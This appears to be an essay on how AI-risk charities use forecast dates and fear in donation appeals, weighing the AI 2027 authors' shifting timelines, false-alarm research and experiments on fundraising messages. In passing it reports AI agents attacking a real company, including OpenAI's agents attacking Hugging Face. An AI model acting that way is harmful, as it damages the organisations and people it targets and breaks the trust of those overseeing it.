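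Richard Ngo replied that anyone who makes big claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and that most people with cleaner records never risked such claims. He thought experts are most useful for showing which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done this better than almost anyone. Another researcher objected that people who have to make decisions need probabilities too. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99 per cent, preventing pandemics matters in only 1 future in 10,000, but at 50 per cent it matters in half.

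Donors are in the position the second researcher described. Someone choosing between an AI charity and a pandemic charity can't act on "take this idea seriously" alone, and someone deciding whether to give this year or next also needs a rough date. So a forecaster's record on dates should matter more to donors than to researchers looking for ideas.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' medians

The best-known recent date comes from the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). The scenario describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, but 2027 was only their modal year, the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were later.

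A forecaster's most likely year for AGI and her median year can be years apart. Suppose she gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 17 per cent in 2028 and 13 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029, and she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that 2027 will pass without AGI.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that he and his co-authors tried to depict what they thought most likely on the broad questions, but had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. He put the probability of the exact goals they gave the AIs at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

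Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo published a history of their forecasts in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table below gives their median dates for AGI, which they define strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half they reported that April.

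| When they held the view | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (a rough reconstruction) | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

People who began following Kokotajlo and Lifland in 2025 saw a predicted doomsday date move three or four years later within nine months. Those who began in 2021 saw Lifland's date move 25 years closer while Kokotajlo's moved about two years later. Lifland initially assumed that people in AI safety lean towards short timelines. In 2022 he found that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

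Newspaper headlines in January 2026 said that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, and that he had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded, replied that its authors had never been confident of any particular year. It said that reporters had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new median. It also admitted that the mistake was easy to make, because the authors had not displayed their old medians prominently.

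Kokotajlo had given his longer median timeline in interviews and in a footnote on the scenario's front page. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a paragraph to its introduction to prevent misunderstandings. But a reader who remembers one thing about the scenario will remember the year in its title, and a footnote can't do much to change that.

### The dates move earlier again

In April 2026 the forecasts reversed direction when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the expected date of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, not the five and a half they had assumed.

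Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent. Forecasters in general also overestimated progress in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, although its writer didn't think that this should change their views much.

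The group went much further on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

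Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

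Their model had failed badly, this time by being too slow. They said so, tried to work out why without reaching firm conclusions, and warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors. Their extrapolations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and one of the later ones relied on company staff's own reports of how much AI helped them.

Other observers read the same news differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that these forecasts rely on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. He wrote that the length of real research tasks AI could finish 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI grew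 far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's estimate concerned Anthropic, which hasn't published data as detailed, so METR and Naam could both be right about different companies.

Forecasts from larger groups have also moved in both directions. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" slipped about nineteen months in roughly a year, from January 2027 in mid-2025 to August 2028 in late July 2026. The date for a more demanding kind of general AI jumped from 2036 to 2043 between July and September 2022, but by July 2026 it was earlier again, at October 2032.

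The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median AGI date of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the definition requires AI to beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The survey predates METR's estimate.

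In December 2026, a charity that wanted to print a predicted date could find respectable support for 2027, 2032 or 2050. If it had printed Kokotajlo's median in January, it would have told donors 2030, but by November his estimate was much earlier.

### Dates the charity gave and dates it didn't

Since the appeals themselves almost never name a year, most of the dates that could embarrass these charities come from other people.

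One commenter on LessWrong described how outsiders come to associate AI safety with short timelines. *AI 2027* has an animated website, a well-known blogger helped write it, and someone made a YouTube video about it. Outsiders keep seeing dates between 2027 and 2029 and reasonably assume that people in AI safety believe them. Forecasts with longer timelines don't have animations, and hardly any outsiders have seen them.

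AI companies also make dated predictions, and Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects that prediction to be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027. It also describes the probability Anthropic meant as hard to pin down, since some of the company's statements sounded like more than 50 per cent. If the prediction fails, some people will probably hold it against everyone who talks about AI arriving soon, including charities that think Anthropic shouldn't be building it.

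Donors are being unfair if they trust a charity less because of a missed date it never endorsed. But if the charity used the forecast in its appeals, for example by linking to *AI 2027* in a mailing as evidence that time is short, donors are entitled to trust it less if the forecast fails.

Appeals that give no date can also lose credibility. "Soon" sets no deadline, so nobody can show that the prediction was right or wrong. A donor who has been reading "soon" for ten years may well decide that too much time has passed for it to be true.

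### Valentine's proposal for 2028

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in mid-2025, Valentine proposed that members of the AI risk movement agree in advance on a date to reconsider their views. If the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as it did when he was writing, he wanted them to pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, which automatically sells a share if its price falls to a set level, because people decide more sensibly before they start losing money than while they are losing it.

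One man expected to hear in 2028 that timelines had turned out a little longer but AGI was still just around the corner. A friend of his had compared such claims to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but is really a loop. His parents tended to think "this again" when they heard about a new threat, having lived through warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that the population would collapse.

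Habryka, whose acquaintances mostly expected 2032 to 2037, replied that 2028 was the wrong date. He estimated that about 80 per cent of recorded predictions would still stand after an uneventful 2028. Another commenter, whose median was 2030 to 2032, said that in 2028 he would simply feel that only a few years were left. A third suggested 2032 or 2034 because he expected that around 2030 companies would become unable to keep increasing computing power so quickly, and that progress would then slow if AI hadn't already transformed the world.

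Valentine asked whether *AI 2027* presented an honest forecast or a timeline chosen because it was short enough to frighten people. Kokotajlo answered that he had believed the timeline, and that his median was now the end of 2028. He added that it had been psychologically nice to have timelines getting longer for once.

Valentine had thought that people were making predictions that could soon be proved wrong, and he conceded that mostly they weren't. This troubled him, because if the alarm was mistaken, people might suffer for another decade before anything showed it. He also said that those who replied had missed his main question. They told him what would lengthen their timelines, but he wanted to know what anyone would expect to see if distress, rather than evidence, was driving the alarm.

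Nobody gave him a good answer. One commenter pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be some evidence that superintelligence was further off, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it would be when it came. The commenter would be more hopeful if AI needed ever more computing power to improve, or if the discovery of better methods slowed down even though companies were using AI to write code. A charity could put conditions like these in an appeal.

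By December 2026, with thirteen months to go, one part of Valentine's proposal looks partly settled. The condition for a pause was that the situation still feel "basically like it does today", meaning mid-2025. That condition will probably not be met if METR's estimate is about right, since AI agents have attacked a real company, Anthropic has listed on the stock market, and AI seems to be speeding up its own development.

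But he also predicted that everything would seem more dire each year whether or not it was. More alarming forecasts can't show whether the situation is worse, since he expected them in either case. Measurements can help if they don't depend on how worried anyone feels. The METR estimate is better evidence than Kokotajlo's fear, although its wide range and Naam's figures from OpenAI leave room for doubt. Anyone revisiting the question in January 2028 could check whether the measured speed-up continued and whether a superhuman AI researcher exists, as Lifland and colleagues now expect.

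### How much trust a missed date should cost

Suppose a donor hears from a forecaster who thinks catastrophe may come by a certain date and from a sceptic who puts the chance at 2 per cent. She doesn't know whose view of the world is more accurate, so she starts by giving them even odds. The date then passes without a catastrophe.

If a forecaster gave the event a 20 per cent chance of happening by the predicted date, a sceptic gave it 2 per cent, and the date passed without it, a donor who had trusted them equally should now have about 45 per cent trust in the forecaster, or 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98). If the forecaster had said 90 per cent, her trust in him should be about 9 per cent, or 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.98).

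| Chance the forecaster gave | Her trust in him after a quiet date |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The more confident a forecaster was, the more credibility they lose when the predicted date passes. One missed 90 per cent forecast does about as much damage as eleven missed 20 per cent forecasts. Low-confidence misses still add up, and after three missed 20 per cent forecasts a donor's trust would be about 35 per cent.

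How much she trusted him beforehand also matters. A loyal supporter's trust would fall from 90 per cent to about 48 per cent after a missed 90 per cent forecast, while a stranger's would fall from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. A charity that watches only its regular donors could easily conclude that the missed date did no harm.

A forecaster who gave low odds will lose less trust when the date passes only if donors remember those odds. Valentine thought most people either ignore a figure like 10 per cent because it's small, or treat the event as certain because it would be so serious. A donor who heard "20 per cent by 2027" but remembers "they said 2027" will lose as much trust as if the forecaster had said 90 per cent or more. To limit that loss, a fundraiser has to make the odds as memorable as the year, which the title *AI 2027* didn't do.

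Donors also have reason to limit how much trust they lose after a missed date. The miss is some evidence about the forecaster's sense of timing, much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and almost no evidence about whether the charity keeps honest accounts. However, people don't always separate these questions, which worried Garfinkel and Habryka.

### What happened after other failed warnings

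Researchers have studied false alarms most closely for tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings aren't followed by a tornado in the area warned. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes that struck the United States between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio (roughly the gap between a typical area and a fairly bad one) was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

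Simmons and Sutter inferred from casualties that people ignored warnings, rather than observing it, and surveys that asked people directly have had mixed results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether they said they would take shelter. People may respond differently to a warning at two in the morning than they say they will in a survey, so this doesn't refute the finding about deaths, but it leaves the size of the false-alarm effect uncertain.

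LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015) bears more directly on what a charity should write. Participants decided, over many simulated nights, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms made little difference. Participants followed the advice more and made better decisions when they also saw the probability of freezing.

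None of these people were donors. A household that takes shelter unnecessarily loses half an hour and finds out the same evening, whereas a donor to an AI charity may wait ten years to learn whether the warning was sound. Still, the road-salt result fits the arithmetic above, and it gives fundraisers a practical reason to state the odds, in addition to the ethical one.

Climate campaigners have a longer record of expired dates. Rode and Fischbeck, in *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts* (2021), collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them (61 per cent) had expired without the catastrophe. Of the 79, 43 per cent were made without mentioning uncertainty. The catastrophe was predicted to be 22 years away on average in predictions made before 2000, and 21 years away in later ones.

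That last finding offers a simple check on AI forecasts. A catastrophe that is always about 20 years away looks a lot like Valentine's loop. Kokotajlo's median was about 52 years away in 2018, eight in 2021 and five in January 2026, so the time remaining has shrunk, though since 2021 it has shrunk by less than the time that has passed. Yudkowsky's early predictions don't fit the climate pattern either, since he gave dates about ten years ahead and later stopped giving them.

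Rode and Fischbeck didn't measure how the public reacted. Philanthropists still gave far more to climate work than to AI safety in the years after the 48 predicted dates passed, so the failed predictions clearly didn't end climate giving. Nobody knows how much more they would have given if those predictions hadn't failed.

*Why Setting a Climate Deadline Is Dangerous* (Asayama and colleagues, 2019) describes how one such date came about. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described emission cuts by 2030 that would fit with limiting warming to 1.5 degrees, and campaigners turned this into a slogan about having twelve years left. The article, which is an argument by climate policy specialists and contains no experiment, warns that a fixed deadline can make drastic measures look justified as it approaches and can breed cynicism when it passes. It argues that the panel itself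 should challenge the slogan in public. The AI Futures Project did something similar in January 2026, about nine months after its scenario came out, when it corrected the newspapers.

The most severe case is Family Radio, a Christian network in California. Its founder, Harold Camping, announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011, and the network and its listeners paid for billboards around the world. When nothing happened, he said the world would end in October, and in March 2012 he admitted he had been wrong to predict a date. Family Radio depended almost entirely on donations, which totaled about $18 million in 2009. Donations fell after the failed prediction, and the network sold large stations serving New York, Philadelphia and the Washington area. According to press reports of its tax filings, its net assets fell from $135 million in 2007 to about $29 million at the end of 2011.

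Family Radio spent much of that money advertising the prophecy, and some of the fall in assets came before the date, so the fall doesn't measure how many donors left. The believers had also been unusually sure. Shortly before 21 May, Augenblick and colleagues offered Family Radio members a choice between $5 immediately and larger sums, up to $500, payable after the date. Nearly all took the $5 (*The Economics of Faith*), which corresponds to the bottom row of the table above, or lower.

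AI charities make much milder claims than Camping did, since they name no day and few of their sources claim certainty. Family Radio's experience would be a fair warning to a charity that told donors the world would end in 2027. The tornado evidence is a closer guide for a charity that says there's a 20 per cent chance, and it suggests a real but modest loss of credibility.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

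A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug before 1 January 2000, and very little broke. Some people took this as proof that the danger had been exaggerated, and others as proof that the repairs had succeeded. It's still hard to say who was right, partly because some countries that had prepared much less also had few problems.

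Valentine wrote that if *AI 2027* doesn't come true, someone could say it failed because so many people read it, and conclude that everyone should carry on as before. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a reasonable way to forecast, especially for people who are calling for a pause. But if AI companies do slow down, an uneventful 2027 won't show whether the forecast was any good.

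A forecaster can keep much more credibility after a predicted date passes if donors believe the warning may have worked. Suppose the forecaster said 90 per cent, the sceptic said 1 per cent, and a donor trusted them equally. If she thinks there was an even chance that a slowdown was enough to push the event past the date, a quiet outcome had a 55 per cent chance on the forecaster's view and a 99 per cent chance on the sceptic's. Her trust in the forecaster then falls to about 36 per cent, instead of 9 per cent if she thinks the warning had no effect.

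If a charity says a predicted date passed because its warning worked, donors can ask for evidence. They can check whether any company paused and for how long. They can also compare the forecaster's intermediate predictions with what happened before the pause, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did when they graded their predictions for 2025. A charity will be easier to believe if it says in advance what a successful warning would look like than if it decides afterwards.

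### Whether the next alarm is false too

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, has argued that past false alarms are much weaker evidence than people think. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams, so the patient stops listening, takes 1,000 and dies. The doctor had said only that each dose *might* be dangerous, and a high enough dose was certain to be.

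Alexander used the same arithmetic as the donor's example. In his case, one theory gives a 2 per cent chance that each new weapon sent to Ukraine will provoke a nuclear strike, and another gives no chance at all. An observer who starts at even odds should still give the first theory a probability of about 48.5 per cent after three weapons and no strike. Alexander admitted that he had made the mistake of dismissing a repeated warning himself. He paid too little attention when Republicans said in 2024 that Joe Biden had dementia, because he thought events had proved them wrong when they said it in 2020 and 2022.

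Alexander says his argument does not cover someone who announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy, because nothing makes that outcome more likely each time. If she keeps giving it a 98 per cent chance and it keeps not happening, people should soon stop believing her. The argument applies to warnings about risks that grow, such as those from a rising dose or an ageing politician. Alexander puts AI in this group because AI that keeps improving must become powerful eventually.

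Many sceptics could accept that AI is close to certain to become powerful at some point and still disagree with an appeal, because it is much less certain that powerful AI will kill everyone. A sceptic may put that chance at 2 per cent, whenever powerful AI arrives. Each more capable system that does no great harm is a little evidence for her view, but it should change her estimate only slightly, because the most dangerous systems haven't been built yet.

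Mowshowitz put the point more bluntly in November, when he wrote that what matters is what happens next, not past predictive failures. That is good advice for people who can judge the evidence on AI directly, but most donors can't, and a forecaster's record is one of the few things they can check. That record should include successful predictions too. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of the years up to 2026, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, anyone who missed its date could have mistaken it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history.

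Alexander's defence fits a timeline claim much better than a window claim. The chance that dangerous AI arrives this year may well rise every year, but the chance that this is the year when a gift counts most need not rise with it. A charity that calls each year especially important is more like the woman with her election warnings than the doctor, unless it can say what has changed since its last appeal.

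## What fear and deadlines do to giving

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) is the fullest public record of what one of these appeals raised. Individual donors gave $1,802,437 in the December 2025 drive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's match added $1.6 million, bringing the total to 56.7 per cent of the $6 million target. MIRI called the drive its largest fundraiser ever.

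Donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 on or after it, including $582,427 on 31 December, almost a third of the total. MIRI estimates that about 350 people gave. The 155 who had given before supplied 62 per cent of the money, an average of roughly $7,200 each, while the 195 new donors gave an average of roughly $3,500. The typical gift was smaller than these averages, since only about 50 people gave around $5,000 or more.

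The appeal carried the same warning about extinction on its first day and its last, so the warning can't by itself explain why giving jumped in the final week. The match expired and the American tax year ended on 31 December, in a season when many people give anyway. The match probably mattered. On MIRI's final count, donors had given about $1.22 million by the end of 30 December, so the fund matched the first $380,000 or so that arrived the next day. The remaining $200,000 that day went unmatched, although donors may not have known that, because MIRI's first count in January was only just over $1.6 million.

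Fear may still have had a considerable effect on giving. A reader could have decided to give on 3 December because the appeal frightened her, then waited until the last day. To find out, MIRI would have had to send a calmer letter to a randomly chosen group. The drive also followed a bestselling book and coincided with a fall in cryptocurrency prices, which MIRI thought might have reduced donations.

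### The gap closed in January

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to reach its fundraiser's goal. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy is Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million. The two gifts totaled about seven times what the 350 donors had given. MIRI says its reserves have roughly tripled.

The effect of a $500 gift in December depends on how the anonymous donor chose the sum, which MIRI hasn't explained. By the January count, MIRI was about $2.8 million short of its target, close to what the donor gave. If the donor meant to fill whatever gap remained, every $100 from small donors saved the large donor $100 and, in effect, went to whatever the large donor funded next. But if the donor stepped in because 350 people had shown support for the new strategy, the small gifts may have brought in far more than their own value.

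None of this makes the December appeal misleading. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, and it couldn't tell readers about gifts that nobody had offered. Still, a small donor who hears of a funding gap should ask which large funders the charity is talking to and what it will do if the fundraiser falls short.

### Fear needs something to do

Most research on frightening messages comes from health campaigns. A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of 127 papers, covering 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 per cent of those in the comparison groups. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do about the threat, and when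 it asked for a single act instead of a habit.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old scholarly dispute over fear appeals, in which opponents say that fear triggers defensive reactions and works only in very rare cases. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a paper on vaccination messages, cites an experiment in which images of sick children, meant to show the danger of disease, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

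The two camps are closer on why a message needs a credible action beside the threat. An older meta-analysis by Witte and Allen, which *Misinformation lingers in memory* also cites, found that fear changed behaviour at least as long as people believed they could protect themselves. The usual explanation is the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about alcohol, sets out:

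1. A message describes a threat, and the reader feels afraid.
2. She wants to get rid of the fear.
3. She can deal with the danger by doing what the message recommends.
4. Or she can deal with the fear itself, by rejecting the message.

In 1953 Janis and Feshbach listed some of the ways people defend themselves against a frightening message. As *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises them, people stop paying attention, become hostile to the person warning them, or forget the message and play the danger down.

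Donation appeals about AI fit this model awkwardly. A smoker who quits lowers his own risk, and a parent who vaccinates a child protects that child. A donor who gives $50 to an AI charity hardly changes her own chance of dying, and she may never learn whether the gift did anything. So an appeal that presents the greatest possible threat, imminent human extinction, can leave her feeling that $50 would make no difference. Fundraisers can reduce this problem by saying what the money buys, as Shapira did when he told viewers that $120,000 of his show's costs was a producer's salary. That probably does more to convince the reader that she can help than another paragraph about the danger. A single gift also fits the finding about one-time acts better than a monthly standing order.

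People may also be persuaded without acting. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear had more effect on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the 54 measured what people did, and it found that the same share got vaccinated whether or not the tetanus flipchart they were shown included a fear appeal.

A climate study that measured donations had a similar result. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-generated letter from an unnamed person in the future, or a letter written as if by their own future child. Both letters increased the parents' empathic concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on how much they gave to an environmental charity. The letters were emotional rather than terrifying,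 so the study is only indirect evidence about fear, but it suggests that an appeal can raise concern without raising donations.

A much larger climate study suggests that hopeful messages work. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 kinds of message on 31,324 Americans and measured financial and political support. The Stanford Daily summarized the main result in its headline, *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

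### Deadlines and reminders

*Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2017) tested deadlines on about 53,000 past donors to a Danish charity that works against hunger and poverty abroad. An anonymous funder would add a small fixed sum for each person who gave by a deadline, which varied at random. The length of the deadline made no difference to how many people gave. Nearly everyone who gave did so in the first two or three days, whether they had three days or a month.

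An earlier version of the study, Damgaard and Gravert (2014), covers about 62,000 people and includes a group that got a reminder three days before a ten-day deadline. These are the results for the e-mails:

| Deadline | People e-mailed | Number who gave | Average gift (kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 8,732 | 31 | 169 |
| 10 days | 8,704 | 30 | 182 |
| 10 days, with reminder | 8,721 | 46 | 349 |
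| 34 days | 2,900 | 9 | 417 |

The reminder raised the number of givers by about half. The last column supports the finding in the title of Aarhus University's *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*. Damgaard's explanation there is that people who feel rushed agree to give but give less.

The university presented that finding with too little caution. In the 2014 version, the average for the longest deadline comes from nine people, so one or two generous donors could have produced it. The working paper's figures for this group are also inconsistent, with an average gift of 417 kroner but a total of 1,650 kroner, which is only about 183 each. The text messages can't resolve the question, because everyone who replied to one gave the same 25 kroner.

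A month may be the worst deadline to set. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) invited people to fill in an online survey that earned money for charity, and gave them a week, a month or no deadline. The group with no deadline responded most and the group with a month responded least. Knowles and colleagues suggest that people given a month may feel free to put the task off and then forget it.

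MIRI's donors did the opposite of the Danish ones and gave mostly at the end. There are several possible reasons. Damgaard and Gravert ran their campaign in late spring to avoid Christmas and the end of the tax year, both of which fell within MIRI's drive. Their match was worth about $2 a person, with no shared total to reach, whereas MIRI's donors could see a large sum that would be lost if they fell short. People who give thousands of dollars also plan their gifts more than people who give $45. The comparison suggests that the match and the calendar contributed more to the last-minute rush than the deadline itself did.

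These experiments do not test timeline claims. A deadline gives donors a specific day to act by, but a warning that AI may be dangerous within three years does not, so it leaves them as tempted as before to put off giving.

### Political fundraising emails

American political campaigns give a sense of how far fundraisers go when little restrains them. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023), by Mathur and colleagues, analysed more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations during the 2020 election cycle. It identified six tactics for getting people to open them.

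Three of the six tactics deceive the reader outright, for example by formatting the sender's name so that a mass mailing looks like part of an ongoing conversation. The median sender used such tactics in 5 per cent of emails. The other three, such as sensational subject lines, don't state anything false but play on the reader's curiosity or pressure her. The median sender used those 37 per cent of the time. The emails themselves may also contain misleading claims about matching donations.

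When the early results appeared in 2020, Vice described the election emails as desperate attempts to trick people into reading them. MPR News' *‘Action required,’ ‘Leadership chose, YOU’* (2026) reported in July that urgent appeals were widespread again before the midterms, with subject lines such as "Please read before deleting."

The AI appeals described earlier look restrained by comparison. MIRI's deadline was the actual end of a real donation match, and MIRI later published what it raised. The comparison is uneven, though, because most of those appeals are public web posts, which have no subject line or sender's name to falsify. One would expect to find such tactics in the emails that AI safety groups send to their subscribers, but nobody seems to have counted them there.

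Mathur and colleagues also found that senders refine their tactics by A/B testing, sending different versions to different people and keeping whichever does better. This is some evidence that pressure works, at least at getting emails opened. But these tests measure what people do within hours or days, so they miss readers who open the email, feel cheated, and stop giving six months later.

### Experiments on AI risk messages

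Several experiments since 2025 have tested warnings about AI on the public, and all found that such warnings can raise concern. Hoes and Gilardi showed stories about existential risk to 10,800 American and British participants. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the stories increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about the harms AI does now. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems, though a finding about individuals doesn't show where funders and regulators put their attention.

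The effect seems to depend on how much people already know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The attendees had chosen to come and all heard the same event, so it's hard to say how widely the result applies. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which gave AI experts articles on AI safety to read, also found only a slight rise in concern, which could have been chance.

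Many people who read appeals on LessWrong or subscribe to MIRI's newsletter have known the argument for years. Their familiarity with it makes them more like the experts than the newcomers, so another warning probably won't change what they believe. If the warning brings in gifts, it may do so by reminding them to give, as the Danish reminder did.

A message can also raise concern without being the one that makes people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and no higher than fourth out of six in any age group. Trippenbach and colleagues think that people push away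 reminders of death, misjudge how fast exponential growth is, and can't connect extinction with their own lives.

Trippenbach and colleagues ranked messages against one another, so their results can't show whether the lowest-ranked message persuades nobody or just fewer people. Three of the four writers work for groups that campaign or advise on AI policy, and the paper's aim was to find messages that could build a mass movement. But a charity that needs 350 donors can still fund itself with a message that fails to move 99 per cent of the public. The researchers acknowledge that people already in the AI safety community seem unusually able to hear about mortal danger and go on working.

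Alarming claims may be better received in conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research as saying that when he tells strangers in bars and airports that he thinks we might all die, they usually want to hear more.

The best evidence on action comes from a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in Britain in March 2026. The 3,467 adults in the trial read about one of AI's harms before the researchers measured their willingness to act. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* says the trial tested 11 arguments. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to the field, reports the results. Environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Over a quarter of all participants signed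 a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured behaviour as well as stated willingness to act.

The trial also found that people were more willing to act on current harms than on later ones. This doesn't show that stressing short timelines would have the same effect, because the trial compared different kinds of harm. A data centre that raises electricity bills differs from extinction in many ways besides timing. Telling readers that extinction is two years away might make it feel near, or they might not believe it.

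Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that disbelief is the main obstacle. Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and conservatives in particular weren't convinced that catastrophe was plausible. The August script replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and the dangers described later in the script no longer came across as fearmongering. The groups were small, this wasn't a randomised trial, and the script changed in other ways too. Still, the result fits the other evidence that real events persuade people better than predictions, whoever makes them.

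In one experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told different groups of American adults that AI able to transform the job market would arrive in 2026, 2030, 2040 or 2060. The date made little difference to when people expected jobs to disappear or to whether they supported policies such as retraining. The experiment was about jobs, though, and people may react differently to a date by which AI could kill them.

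None of these studies measured donations. Those that went beyond attitudes mostly counted petition signatures, as did Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and jobs. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab wrote that "virtually no empirical research exists" on mobilising people around AI governance. It planned to measure outcomes such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. No published experiment seems to have compared donations from people told that dangerous AI is two years away with donations from people told it is twenty years away.

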